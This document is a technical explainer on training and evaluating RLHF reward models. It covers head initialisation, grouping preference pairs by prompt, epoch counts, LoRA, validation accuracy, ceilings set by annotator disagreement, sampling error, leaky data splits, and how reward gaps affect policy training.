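The backbone starts with trained weights, but the head has to start with random ones. Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. draw them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden vector. If the vector's entries are about 1 in size, the first scores will be too. With a standard deviation of 1 and 4,096 entries, the first scores would typically be around 64 in size. If the rejected response started 64 points above the preferred one, the loss for that pair would be 64, compared with 0.69 for a pair with equal scores.

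A randomly initialized head also pushes the backbone in a random direction at first. The gradient of $w \cdot h_T$ with respect to $h_T$ is $w$, which has nothing to do with quality before training. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that training the whole model with an untrained head made the model worse in the initial stage. The remedy was to train the head alone first, with the backbone frozen, and then train both together.

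With the usual small learning rates, the head's weights barely change. The standard optimiser, Adam, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. Huang and colleagues made about 1,450 updates with a learning rate that started at 0.000003 and fell steadily, so each head weight could change by about 0.002 in total, compared with a typical starting size of 0.016 for a hidden vector of 4,096 entries. Most of the learning therefore happens in the backbone, which learns to move the vectors of good responses along whatever direction the head started with. This may be one reason the starting weights matter. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the head's initial weights and the order of the data affected the results, so they trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data.

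The seed also changes the general level of the scores. In Huang and colleagues' runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points for the average score on validation data, but only 0.3 percentage points for accuracy. Developers therefore shift the scores after training so that a known set of responses averages zero. Ouyang and colleagues used their labellers' example responses, while Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used human-written reference summaries. The shift leaves every ranking unchanged, but it matters when developers assign a fixed score, such as −1 for an unfinished response. That score is a penalty when ordinary responses score around 0, but if they scored around −5, it would be a bonus and the policy would learn never to finish.

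### Keeping one prompt's pairs together

When a labeller ranks nine responses to a prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset. A single pass through it made the reward model overfit, learning peculiarities of the training pairs that didn't carry over to new ones. With nine responses per ranking, that single pass used each response eight times, usually in separate updates.

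They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, so that each response contributed to only one update per pass. The overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved greatly. The change also saved computing time, because the model scored each of the nine responses once instead of processing 72 texts for 36 separate pairs. Lambert notes that averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

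It is still worth keeping several pairs per prompt. In an open recipe from March 2024, Xiong, Dong and Yang compared a dataset with one pair per prompt to one with several, which had 267,416 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 62,793. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the larger dataset raised accuracy on RewardBench from 41 to 47 per cent for difficult chat questions, from 39 to 45 for safety and from 78 to 81 for reasoning. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so each response appears in at most three pairs, and the risk from repetition is smaller than with nine responses per prompt.

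Grouping related pairs in the same update can take extra work with current software. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the guide to a library for training language models, specifies exactly two responses per entry, so developers with longer rankings have to split them into pairs and handle any grouping themselves. *HelpSteer3* (2025) grouped pairs to train a reward model that scores edited responses. It paired the good edit of a response with a bad edit and with the unedited text, then put both pairs in the same update.

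### One epoch or two

Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data, because further epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened its validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference. *HelpSteer3* also stopped after one epoch, even though its dataset was so small that an epoch took only 94 updates.

During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so it can predict the label only by applying what it learned from other pairs. From the second epoch on, it can also lower the loss by memorising labels, including wrong ones, because widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss.

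*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes changing the labels instead of stopping training early. After each epoch, the method moves every label towards the probability that the current model predicts. If response A won and the model gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning, the label moves from 1 towards 0.7. The target reward gap for that pair is then finite, so further training does less to widen the gap.

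More recent evidence suggests that a second epoch can help. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. They tested the models on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Many runs started from Tulu 3, open chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and others from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The training data were the preference pairs made for Tulu 3 or the Skywork pairs.

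| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu pairs | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu pairs | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu pairs | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork pairs | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu pairs | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

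A second epoch raised the score by about 3 points for Tulu models trained on Tulu pairs at the two lower learning rates. The gains in the last two rows are too small to mean much, since two one-epoch runs by Malik and colleagues with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch lowered the score by about 3 points, so the right number of epochs depends on the learning rate. InstructGPT's rate of 0.000009 lies between the two higher rates in the table, although its model and data were very different.

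The disagreement may also arise partly because Ouyang and colleagues saw the deterioration in validation loss, while Malik and colleagues measured accuracy. If a reward model orders 70 per cent of the validation pairs correctly, with a score gap of 1 in every pair, right or wrong, its loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every gap, accuracy stays at 70 per cent but the loss rises to 0.73, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. To avoid such overconfidence, developers can save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, as *HelpSteer2* did over two epochs.

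### An open reproduction and later settings

Huang and colleagues reproduced the TL;DR summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with public code and Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained each SFT model on 116,722 reference summaries, then added a reward head and trained for one epoch on the TL;DR comparisons, with 64 pairs per batch. Stiennon and colleagues had tried at least seven learning rates for their reward models. Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 throughout and ran every model size with four seeds on a machine with eight H100 processors. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes a model's outputs differ from one pass to the next.

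| Model size | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy was almost as high on news articles as on Reddit posts, although the training pairs included no news. The smallest model predicted human choices better than chance but disagreed with GPT-3.5 more than half the time. Increasing model size from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters improved accuracy less than the previous increase did.

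DPO models were also trained on the same pairs in the same order. A DPO model's token probabilities imply a score for each response, and these scores were less accurate than the reward models' at all three sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the reward model's linear head makes the task easier. A modest change in the hidden vector can produce a large change in the head's score, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

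Later recipes look much the same, except that they often start from finished chat models and sometimes train for two epochs.

| Recipe | Starting model | Epochs | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7B SFT model | 1 | 0.000005 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6B GPT-3 tuned on public datasets | 1 | 0.000009 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia SFT models, 1B to 6.9B | 1 | 0.000003 |
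| Xiong and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 | 0.000005 |
| *Skywork-Reward* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Malik and colleagues, best run on Tulu pairs from this start | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 2 | 0.000003 |

Malik and colleagues give the most complete of the newer recipes. They combined about 270,000 Tulu pairs, labelled by GPT-4o, with the Skywork pairs. Starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the best run on the combined data scored 68.2, compared with 63.5 for the Tulu pairs alone and 66.7 for the Skywork pairs alone. The combined data also scored highest with every other starting model they tried it on, and using only a sample of either dataset lowered the scores. Training these models does not require a large computing cluster. Xiong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on several hundred thousand pairs in about 11 hours with eight A100 processors.

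### Does the starting checkpoint matter?

Ouyang and colleagues started their final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public language tasks. They chose it "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results when starting from the original GPT-3 or the SFT model. They avoided a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training was less stable and PPO would have needed far more computing power.

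Malik and colleagues found larger differences. They trained reward models on the combined data from several checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) and reported the best run for each. Tulu 3 suits this test because it applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) in sequence to the same pretrained Llama model.

| Starting checkpoint | Average | Factuality | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
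| Llama 3.1 8B Base (pretrained only) | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after RL | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base (pretrained only) | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Starting from an SFT model instead of the pretrained one added 3.3 points. The later Tulu stages added half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Llama Instruct comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu but scored 4 points higher, so how a developer fine-tunes the model seems to matter more than the number of stages.

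Using the Instruct version instead of the pretrained one raised the average score by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, and about half of each gain came from one of the six categories. That category has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores those answers about equally and above wrong ones.

Reward models also inherit strengths from their starting models. The one built on Qwen Instruct scored 71.6 on maths, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times the size, scored 69.9. Reward models inherit a bias towards their starting models' responses too. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own starting model, or a closely related model, somewhat higher than the other groups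 did.

No model family is best in every recipe. Qwen Instruct scored slightly higher than Llama Instruct in the table, but in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Malik and colleagues also tested, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 and the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B scored 78.4. A strong reward model can also start from a pretrained model. The largest reward model in *HelpSteer2* started from one with 340 billion parameters and reached first place on the original RewardBench with 92.0 per cent.

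However, benchmark scores alone aren't enough to choose which model to build an RLHF reward model on. When Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu SFT model with PPO, reward models built on Llama Instruct produced worse policies than lower-scoring reward models built on Tulu checkpoints.

### Training only part of the network

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory. The least demanding alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only the head. Developers can then compute each response's final hidden vector once and fit the head's 4,096 weights by logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors in each pair. But SFT does little to make the model encode a response's quality in that vector, because there is nothing left to predict after the end of the text. If the frozen vector omits something people care about, training the head cannot recover it.

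The evidence against training only the head is indirect. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) finds that tuning only the final layers does worse than low-rank adaptation (LoRA) when the frozen layers represent the new task poorly. This finding is based on mathematical proofs and very small networks rather than reward models.

LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + A_1A_2$. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes it this way. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, $A_1$ has 128 columns and $A_2$ has 128 rows, and together they contain about 1 million weights. Training changes only the thin matrices and the head, but the thin matrices can alter the output of every layer the developer adds them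 to.

Published comparisons favour LoRA for training reward models. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* found no significant difference in quality between full training and rank-128 LoRA with a trained head. Google's *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compared the two methods on six datasets, including summarisation, assistant responses and questions about images. Results were comparable, but LoRA made reward-model training up to 90 per cent faster and used up to 50 per cent less memory.

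Work on other tasks gives some reason for caution about LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which is about detecting unsafe prompts, cites a comparison in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. That comparison used the same training procedure for both methods and 10 to 20 seeds. A gap of that size would be hard to see in a single reward-model run. The placement of the added matrices also matters. In another comparison the paper cites, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when applied to only two of the matrices in each attention layer, but matched it when applied to every linear layer.

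## What validation accuracy measures

Developers compare reward models mainly by validation accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_k > 0]$$

Each term of the sum is 1 when the score gap $\Delta_k$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Scoring responses at random gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. An accuracy well below that means the model systematically favours the wrong response. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports reward models with an accuracy of only 35 per cent on code and maths pairs.

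Validation accuracy depends partly on how ties are counted. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher, so a model that gave every response the same score would get 0 per cent. If each tie counted as half a success, that model would get 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. Ties occur in practice because many programs store scores in a 16-bit format that can only represent numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.03.

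### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Validation accuracy depends only on which response in each pair the model scores higher, while the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. The logistic function converts this gap into the model's probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, on pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, a calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time.

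Three invented models show how much accuracy leaves out. All of them order 70 per cent of the validation pairs correctly.

| Model | Confidence in its choice | Share correct | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every pair | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| B | 90% on half the pairs, just over 50% on the rest | 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.509 |
| C | 95% on every pair | 70% | 70% | 0.935 |

Models A and B are both calibrated, but B has the lower loss because it distinguishes clear pairs from doubtful ones. Model C has the highest loss because it is overconfident. Dividing all its scores by about 3.5 fixes this and turns it into model A, without changing which response ranks higher in any pair. Rescaling cannot turn A into B, because A has not learned which pairs are clear.

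Bai and colleagues checked calibration by grouping test pairs by score gap and comparing the accuracy in each group with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration matters in RLHF because the policy learns from the scores themselves. If people prefer the higher-scoring response 88 per cent of the time when the gap is 2, then a 2-point rise in reward predicts how much more people will prefer the policy's responses. Bai and colleagues limit this conclusion to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they tested.

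### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100 per cent if people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B, and the validation label comes from one person picked at random. The reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it always favours the same one. If it favours A, it matches the label with probability $p$, and if it favours B, with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is side with the majority on every pair, which gives

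$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average over pairs of } \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

If 90 per cent of people agree on which response is better in half of the pairs, and 60 per cent agree in the other half, the maximum expected validation accuracy is 75 per cent.

Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer response A on half of the pairs, and 60 per cent prefer it on the other half. An ideal reward model, which always picks the majority choice, matches a single annotator's label 75 per cent of the time on average. Two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share who prefer A. This gives 82 per cent agreement on the first half and 52 per cent on the second, or 67 per cent on average, because each annotator sometimes takes the minority view. A reward model can therefore match single labels 8 percentage points more often than annotators match each other, without any measurement error.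 On a single pair, the model's possible advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, when 75 per cent of annotators prefer the same response.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test whether a model can score higher than annotators' agreement with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one known variable, and a simple classifier learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators' labels, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive items found. Models could still outscore the annotators when the annotators had different thresholds, but scored lower than the annotators when the models lacked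 enough of the information the annotators used. Simulations with higher annotator agreement also tended to have more accurate models, so agreement still gave some idea of how accurate a model would be.

The agreement rate puts limits on the ceiling even when nobody knows $p$ for each pair. If two random annotators agree at a rate $a$, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

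This follows from the quantity $d = 2\max(p, 1-p) - 1$, which is 0 for an evenly split pair and 1 for a unanimous one. The ceiling is $(1 + \text{mean of } d)/2$, and the agreement rate is $(1 + \text{mean of } d^2)/2$. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the mean of $d^2$ and at most the square root of the mean of $d^2$. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and highest when every pair has the same $d$. For 67 per cent agreement, the ceiling lies between 67 and 79 per cent, which includes the 75 per cent in the example.

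Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting more labels per pair. In the example, using the majority vote of three annotators as the validation label raises it from 75 to 81 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data. One labeller agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the most common choice of three labellers. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair, because that gave them more pairs for the same work.

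With only a few labels per pair, the average majority share overestimates the ceiling. Suppose annotators choose at random on every pair, so that the ceiling is 50 per cent. Three annotators will all agree on a quarter of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so the average majority share is 75 per cent. The agreement rate between annotators doesn't have this bias, and it can be used with the limits above to give a range for the ceiling. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets with several labels per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

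The derivation also assumes that the text doesn't reveal who gave the label. In Anthropic's data it might, because the labeller also wrote the user's side of the conversation, and early on about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data. A model that recognised a labeller's writing could learn that person's tastes and exceed the ceiling for the whole group.

The ceiling is on how often a reward model matches the labels, and the response labelled as preferred isn't always the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that labellers may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful. A reward model that penalised invented links would lose accuracy on those pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*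 (2026) adds that some labels reflect no preference, because the interface required labellers to answer even when they didn't have one.

### Reward models beside their annotators

Published accuracies are often close to human agreement and sometimes a few points below it. The table's last column applies the limits derived above.

| Data | Reward model's accuracy | Human agreement | Possible ceiling |
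|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 68.9% (Huang and colleagues' largest model) | 72% between labellers | 72–83% |
| News summaries, from a model trained on TL;DR | 66.5% | 66.9% between labellers | 67–79% |
| InstructGPT | 72.4 ± 0.4% | 72.6 ± 1.5% between labellers | 73–84% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | above 63% | about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | at least 63% |
| Arena votes in *DualEval* | 71.5–87.5%, depending on subject | not reported | unknown |

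For TL;DR, the agreement rate comes from the training data and the accuracy from Huang and colleagues' validation pairs. Agreement within the project ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least skilled labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most skilled on the easiest. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95 per cent of the time, so at least some of the usual disagreement arose because one person had missed something.

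The InstructGPT reward model predicted its labellers' choices about as well as the labellers predicted each other's. It may still have had room to improve, since the ceiling on accuracy could be up to 11 points higher. To test whether the model had learned the habits of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell to 69.6 ± 0.9 per cent, about 3 points lower than for labellers in the training data. They separately hired people who contributed no training data, and these people agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time. That figure isn't a benchmark for the 69.6 per cent, because the fifth group came from the original labellers.

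The agreement rate for Anthropic's data instead measures how often researchers agreed with crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues compared the two groups on about 320 test pairs, so the margin of error is roughly 5 points either way. The reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, and its accuracy was several points higher on the full test set than on these pairs. Agreement between researchers and crowdworkers doesn't limit how well a model can predict the crowdworkers' choices. If all the crowdworkers shared a taste that the researchers didn't have, agreement between the two groups would be low, but a model could still predict the crowdworkers' choices perfectly.

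Reward models have also scored higher than people on a test with fixed answers. On Anthropic's 221 comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues' model scored 86 per cent, while another research group had reported a mean human score of 75 per cent.

*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models against the votes of Arena users. The better one, which comes from the same developers as the paper, scored 73.9 per cent on coding, 87.5 on maths, 71.5 on miscellaneous requests and 74.2 on general ones. Without knowing how often users agree with each other on each subject, we cannot tell whether the model is better at judging maths or users agree more about it.

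The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0 per cent of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5 per cent about which was safer, but only 61.7 per cent when they had to combine both qualities in a single preference. Agreement varies by task too. In *HREF* (2024), it ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across 11 categories of request, even though the annotators had university degrees and had passed a qualification test. Those annotators could choose a tie, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others.

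If annotators from the same pool agree 60 to 70 per cent of the time, the ceiling on a model's accuracy can be anywhere from 60 to 82 per cent. For TL;DR, the measured agreement of 72 per cent puts the ceiling above 70. For Anthropic's data, the measured agreement of 63 per cent is only a lower limit on the ceiling. These figures don't support the widely repeated claim in *RewardBench* (Lambert et al.) that older validation sets, such as these two, have "ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because annotators disagree. *RewardBench* cites *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) for this range, but there it describes how often annotators agree, not how accurate a model can be.

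*RewardBench*'s own results also support this, though less firmly. Its best models averaged about 75 per cent on four older test sets, including both datasets in the claim. But the average also included the 221 comparisons on which Anthropic's model scored 86. The best model on these older sets averaged 75.3. If it had also scored 86 on those comparisons, its average on the other three sets would be about 72.

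Richie and colleagues warn that researchers who mistake human agreement for the limit on accuracy may abandon a dataset that could still improve their models, and pay for new annotations they don't need.

### Sampling error

A validation set is a sample, so accuracy would come out slightly different on another set of pairs. If the true accuracy is $q$ and the $n$ pairs are independent, the 95 per cent margin is about

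$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

At 70 per cent accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of sampling error is 2.8 percentage points either way. It is 9.0 points with 100 pairs and 0.9 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. *DualEval* had 195 coding pairs, on which the weaker reward model scored 57.3 per cent. The margin for that score is 6.9 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

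When two reward models judge the same pairs, comparing their separate margins of error is usually too cautious, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs that exactly one model gets right. Suppose one model scores 70 per cent and another 72 on the same 1,000 pairs. If exactly one model is right on 80 pairs, and the better model is right on 50 of them, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. If exactly one is right on 400 pairs, split 210 to 190, the margin grows to 3.9 points. Readers can't tell which case applies if a developer reports only the two accuracies.

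The formula underestimates the margin when the pairs are related. If each prompt supplies 36 pairs and the model's successes on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 4.5 times as large, and the margin for 1,000 pairs grows from 2.8 points to about 6. One remedy is to resample whole prompts with replacement many times and measure how much the accuracy varies. Human agreement rates also need margins, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals for them along with an analysis of where annotators disagree.

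### How a split can mislead

Accuracy on held-out pairs is only informative if the model can't predict them from memorised training data. Suppose a labeller ranks nine responses to a prompt, and a developer randomly puts 10 per cent of all pairs in the validation set. Each response in a validation pair will also appear in about six training pairs. A model that had memorised which responses won most often could reconstruct the labeller's ranking and predict nearly all the held-out pairs correctly. It would also reproduce the labeller's mistakes, so its accuracy could rise above the limit that labeller disagreement sets for new prompts.

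Splitting a conversation between the training and validation sets can leak the label more directly. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued with the response the person had chosen, and a typical conversation contained about four comparisons. The prompt for the third comparison therefore includes the winner of the first. If the third is in the training set and the first is in the validation set, the model has already been trained on a prompt containing the chosen response but not the rejected one. It is uncertain how much this helps a reward model, especially after a single epoch, but keeping each conversation entirely in one set prevents it.

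Splitting by exact prompt isn't always enough, because users often send the same template with one detail changed. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and accepted no more than 200 prompts per user. Duplicates can also appear across datasets. Lambert and colleagues warn that some reward models may have trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two chatbot tests that supplied many of *RewardBench*'s pairs.

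A clean split can still mislead if most of its pairs are easy. One group of pairs in *RewardBench* sets answers from GPT-4 Turbo against those of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Three reward models from 2024 had exactly the same accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, but very different results on its harder ones:

| Reward model | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% |
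| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 58.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% |

ArmoRM would lead RM-Mistral by about 4 points on a validation set of 80 per cent ordinary questions and 20 per cent difficult ones, and by 15 if the proportions were reversed.

Removing doubtful pairs also raises measured accuracy. If a model scores 70 per cent on a set in which one pair in five is labelled at random, it will score 75 per cent after the developer removes those pairs. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest expressed preference, and *DualEval* left out ties. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only high-confidence validation labels, and set the confidence threshold so that those labels would match the researchers' choices 80 per cent of the time. Each choice is reasonable, but accuracies measured under different rules aren't comparable. A length limit can also change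 measured accuracy by changing which pairs remain.

### Accuracy by subgroup and by strength of preference

An average accuracy is more useful alongside separate results for the kinds of request the reward model will judge. The results for each subgroup should include the number of pairs, the accuracy with its margin and, if available, the human agreement rate. The average also depends on how the subgroups are weighted. *DualEval*'s better model averages 76.8 per cent if its four subjects count equally, but 75.3 per cent if every pair counts equally. Developers who look at many subgroups should expect some false alarms, because about one in twenty will fall outside its 95 per cent margin by chance.

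Validation pairs can also be grouped by properties other than subject. Bai and colleagues grouped theirs by position in the conversation and found that accuracy was slightly higher at the first exchange and nearly constant after that. They also measured accuracy on only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell as they raised the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. A policy produces more of these high-scoring pairs as it improves.

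Reporting accuracy by strength of preference separates a model's mistakes from people's disagreement. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of people agreed on half the pairs and 60 per cent on the other half. Two reward models could both score 70 per cent on that data:

| | Accuracy on clear pairs | Accuracy on contested pairs | Sides with the majority (clear, contested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 86% | 54% | 95%, 70% |
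| Model E | 82% | 58% | 90%, 90% |

Model E matches the majority preference more often overall, but it makes twice as many mistakes on the clear pairs, where nine in ten people prefer the same response. Overall accuracy does not show this tradeoff, and which model is better depends on how much those mistakes matter to the developer.

Annotators can supply the strength of a preference, either as a rating such as "much better" or as the share of annotators who chose each response. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues used reward models to estimate the strength. They trained ten on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps for every pair. In one pair with an average gap near zero, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other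 asked what kind of program the user wanted.

They then sorted the validation pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4 per cent of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, where the reward models had most firmly rejected the human label. Many of the reward models' most confident apparent errors may therefore be labelling mistakes, although GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a bias that the crowdworkers didn't have.

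Developers can also test whether a reward model identifies contested pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and measured both this ability and accuracy on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. For a Bradley-Terry model, the test treats a predicted preference close to 50 per cent as a sign that people disagree. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Models A and B in the first table would score very differently on this test despite their equal accuracy, because A has the same confidence in every pair.

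## Whether higher accuracy yields a better trained policy

Developers care about validation accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. A model that ranks more held-out pairs correctly should also rank more pairs of the policy's responses correctly, so training should reinforce the better response more often. This reasoning assumes that the policy learns only from the order of the scores, that the reward model ranks the policy's responses as accurately as the held-out ones, and that all its mistakes do similar harm. None of these assumptions holds in general, but accuracy is still a good guide for some uses of a reward model.

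### Same order, different policy

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two responses to a prompt. Since the optimal RLHF policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, the probability of the better one becomes

$$\pi^*(\text{better}) = \sigma(\Delta / \beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward model that scores the better response higher by 1 raises that probability from 50 to 88 per cent. A model that scores it higher by only 0.01 raises the probability to 50.5 per cent. Both models order the pair correctly, so they have the same accuracy on that pair.

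Changing $\beta$ can make up for gaps that are all too small, but not for uneven ones. For example, two reward models can both have 100 per cent accuracy and an average gap of 1 on two prompts of this kind. If the gap is 1 on each prompt, the optimal policy produces the better response 88 per cent of the time. If the gaps are 1.99 and 0.01, the optimal policy produces the better response 98 per cent of the time on one prompt and 50.5 per cent on the other, an average of 74 per cent.

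### Reward variance

The size of the gaps also affects how fast the policy improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate the speed to reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy:

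$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\left[\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr)^2\right]$$

For the two equally likely responses above, the variance is 0.25 with a gap of 1 and 0.000025 with a gap of 0.01. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. The gradient is close to zero when all the likely responses score nearly the same.

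Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for both true quality and the reward model's own score, however accurate the model is. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, they also show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others.

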